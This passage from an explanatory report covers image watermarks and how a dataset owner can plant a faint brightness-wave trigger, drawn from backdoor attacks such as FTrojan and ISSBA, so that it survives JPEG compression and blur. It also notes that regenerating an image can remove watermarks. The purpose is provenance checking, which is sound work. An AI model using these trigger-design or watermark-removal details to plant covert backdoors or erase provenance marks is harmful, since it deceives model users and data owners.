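Some companies watermark the pictures their image generators produce so that people can later recognise them as AI-generated. Either the generator adds the watermark as it creates the picture, or a separate program adds it afterwards. In both cases, a dedicated decoder reads the watermark.

A decoder might, for example, read 48 bits from a picture and compare them with a secret key. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match with a probability of one half. If the bits are independent, the probability of at least 41 matches is

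$$\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\,2^{-48}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

The mark can thus lose seven bits to compression and still provide good evidence.

A watermark that a decoder can read reliably at low JPEG quality may still leave no measurable trace in a classifier trained on the same images. The decoder's designers know the pattern and can train the decoder on compressed, cropped and blurred images. A dataset owner depends on a classifier trained by someone else, which has to learn the mark as a side effect of another task. ISSBA, for example, has its own decoder, but the decoder isn't used when the classifier classifies an image.

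By 2025, researchers had shown that redrawing a picture with a second generative model can remove watermarks, even many of those with a dedicated decoder. Finding a faint mark is therefore evidence that someone used the owner's data, but its absence doesn't prove that nobody did.

### A mark for a set of 224-pixel photographs

Suppose an owner wants to publish 50,000 photographs and expects people to train networks on them at 224 × 224 pixels. Publishing the files at that size avoids one round of resizing, which could blur the mark or change its scale.

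A patch 18 to 28 pixels wide, in the range discussed earlier, would be easy to see. The owner wants the pictures to look normal, so a wave in the brightness channel is a better starting point. The table compares waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are equal, assuming they line up with JPEG's blocks. Amplitude is the largest change to any pixel.

| Length of one cycle | Cycles across the image | JPEG step at quality 75 | Smallest amplitude that survives in a flat area | Left after 3 × 3 averaging | Left after halving the width |
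|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 14 | 6 | 0.8 levels | 90% | 96% |
| 8 pixels | 28 | 8 | 1.0 levels | 65% | 85% |
| 4 pixels | 56 | 34 | 4.3 levels | 11% | 50% |
| 2.7 pixels | 84 | 60 | 7.5 levels | 2% | 15% |

The 8-pixel wave survives much better than the finer ones and repeats often enough to benefit from the size of the image. With an amplitude of 4 levels, it changes a typical pixel by 2 levels, for a PSNR of 42 dB. Each JPEG block then contains a coefficient of 16, which survives in a flat area even at quality 50, where the quantization step is also 16. The wave fits exactly 28 times into the width and starts at a crest, so flipping the picture doesn't change the wave.

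A rough calculation shows how much a larger image could help. A 224-pixel picture has 28 × 28 = 784 blocks. If the picture's own coefficient at this frequency typically varies by 25 from block to block, its average over all the blocks varies by about 25/28 ≈ 0.9. The mark, at 16, is 18 times as large as that variation. In a 32-pixel picture, which has only 16 blocks, it would be only 2.6 times as large. Neighbouring blocks often show the same texture, so the real advantage is smaller.

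The owner can't tell from the calculation whether a classifier will learn the wave. At the same frequency, a single FTrojan wave had an ASR of only 13.7% on CIFAR-10, though it was fainter and confined to colour. The owner therefore has to train at least one network on the marked files. If the network doesn't learn the mark, the owner can raise the amplitude, mark more images or try a shorter wave.

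People may notice the mark even at a PSNR of 42 dB. On the monitor described earlier, the wave has about 5 cycles per degree, a frequency at which people see changes in brightness fairly well, so it could appear as a faint grid in a clear sky. Making it weaker in plain areas and stronger in textured ones would hide it better, much as Cox and colleagues' multiplication makes the mark stronger in large coefficients. The owner should show samples to people who haven't seen the originals.

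Varying the amplitude would also help, for instance with 4 levels on half of the marked images and 6 on the rest. Lin and colleagues found that a mixture of intensities made a network respond over a wider range. The owner could use 8 levels for the queries, since a stronger version of the same pattern usually works at least as well and leaves a margin for compression by the service.

Before publication, the owner should repeat the training with typical crops and flips, once on the original files and once on copies saved at JPEG quality 75. The owner should also test blurred and resized queries. The ASR doesn't have to stay near 100%, because 40% was enough in the counting test with 50 queries. Every test needs unmarked pictures for comparison, because a network may often give the target label without the watermark. The age-estimation network that Pasquini and Böhme tested gave it to at least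 40% of pictures even when they had covered the trigger completely, so a 40% rate on that network would not be evidence of a watermark.

Other datasets need different watermarks. The next table gives attack success rates (ASRs) from the CIFAR-10 tests, using FTrojan as the example of a frequency-domain trigger and low-frequency triggers as the example of optimised ones.

| | Patch | Frequency-domain mark | Optimised mark |
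|---|---|---|---|
| Form for 224-pixel photographs | 18 to 28 pixels wide, near the centre | Brightness wave about 8 pixels long | Low-frequency change found with a surrogate model |
| After light JPEG compression | 97.9% | 9.4% | 89.9% |
| After a 3 × 3 blur | 15.1% | 6.5% | 98.5% |
| Flips and shifts | Fails unless its position varied in training | A symmetrical wave survives flips | Can fail unless its position varied in training |
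| Gain from a larger image | None at a fixed size | Possible if the pattern repeats | Small if the pattern is smooth |
| Main weakness | Easy to find, and crops can remove it | Too fine to survive or too slow to learn | May also affect unmarked models |
| Best use | Models that receive pictures from a camera | Photographs published at the training size | Datasets in which the owner can mark only a few images |
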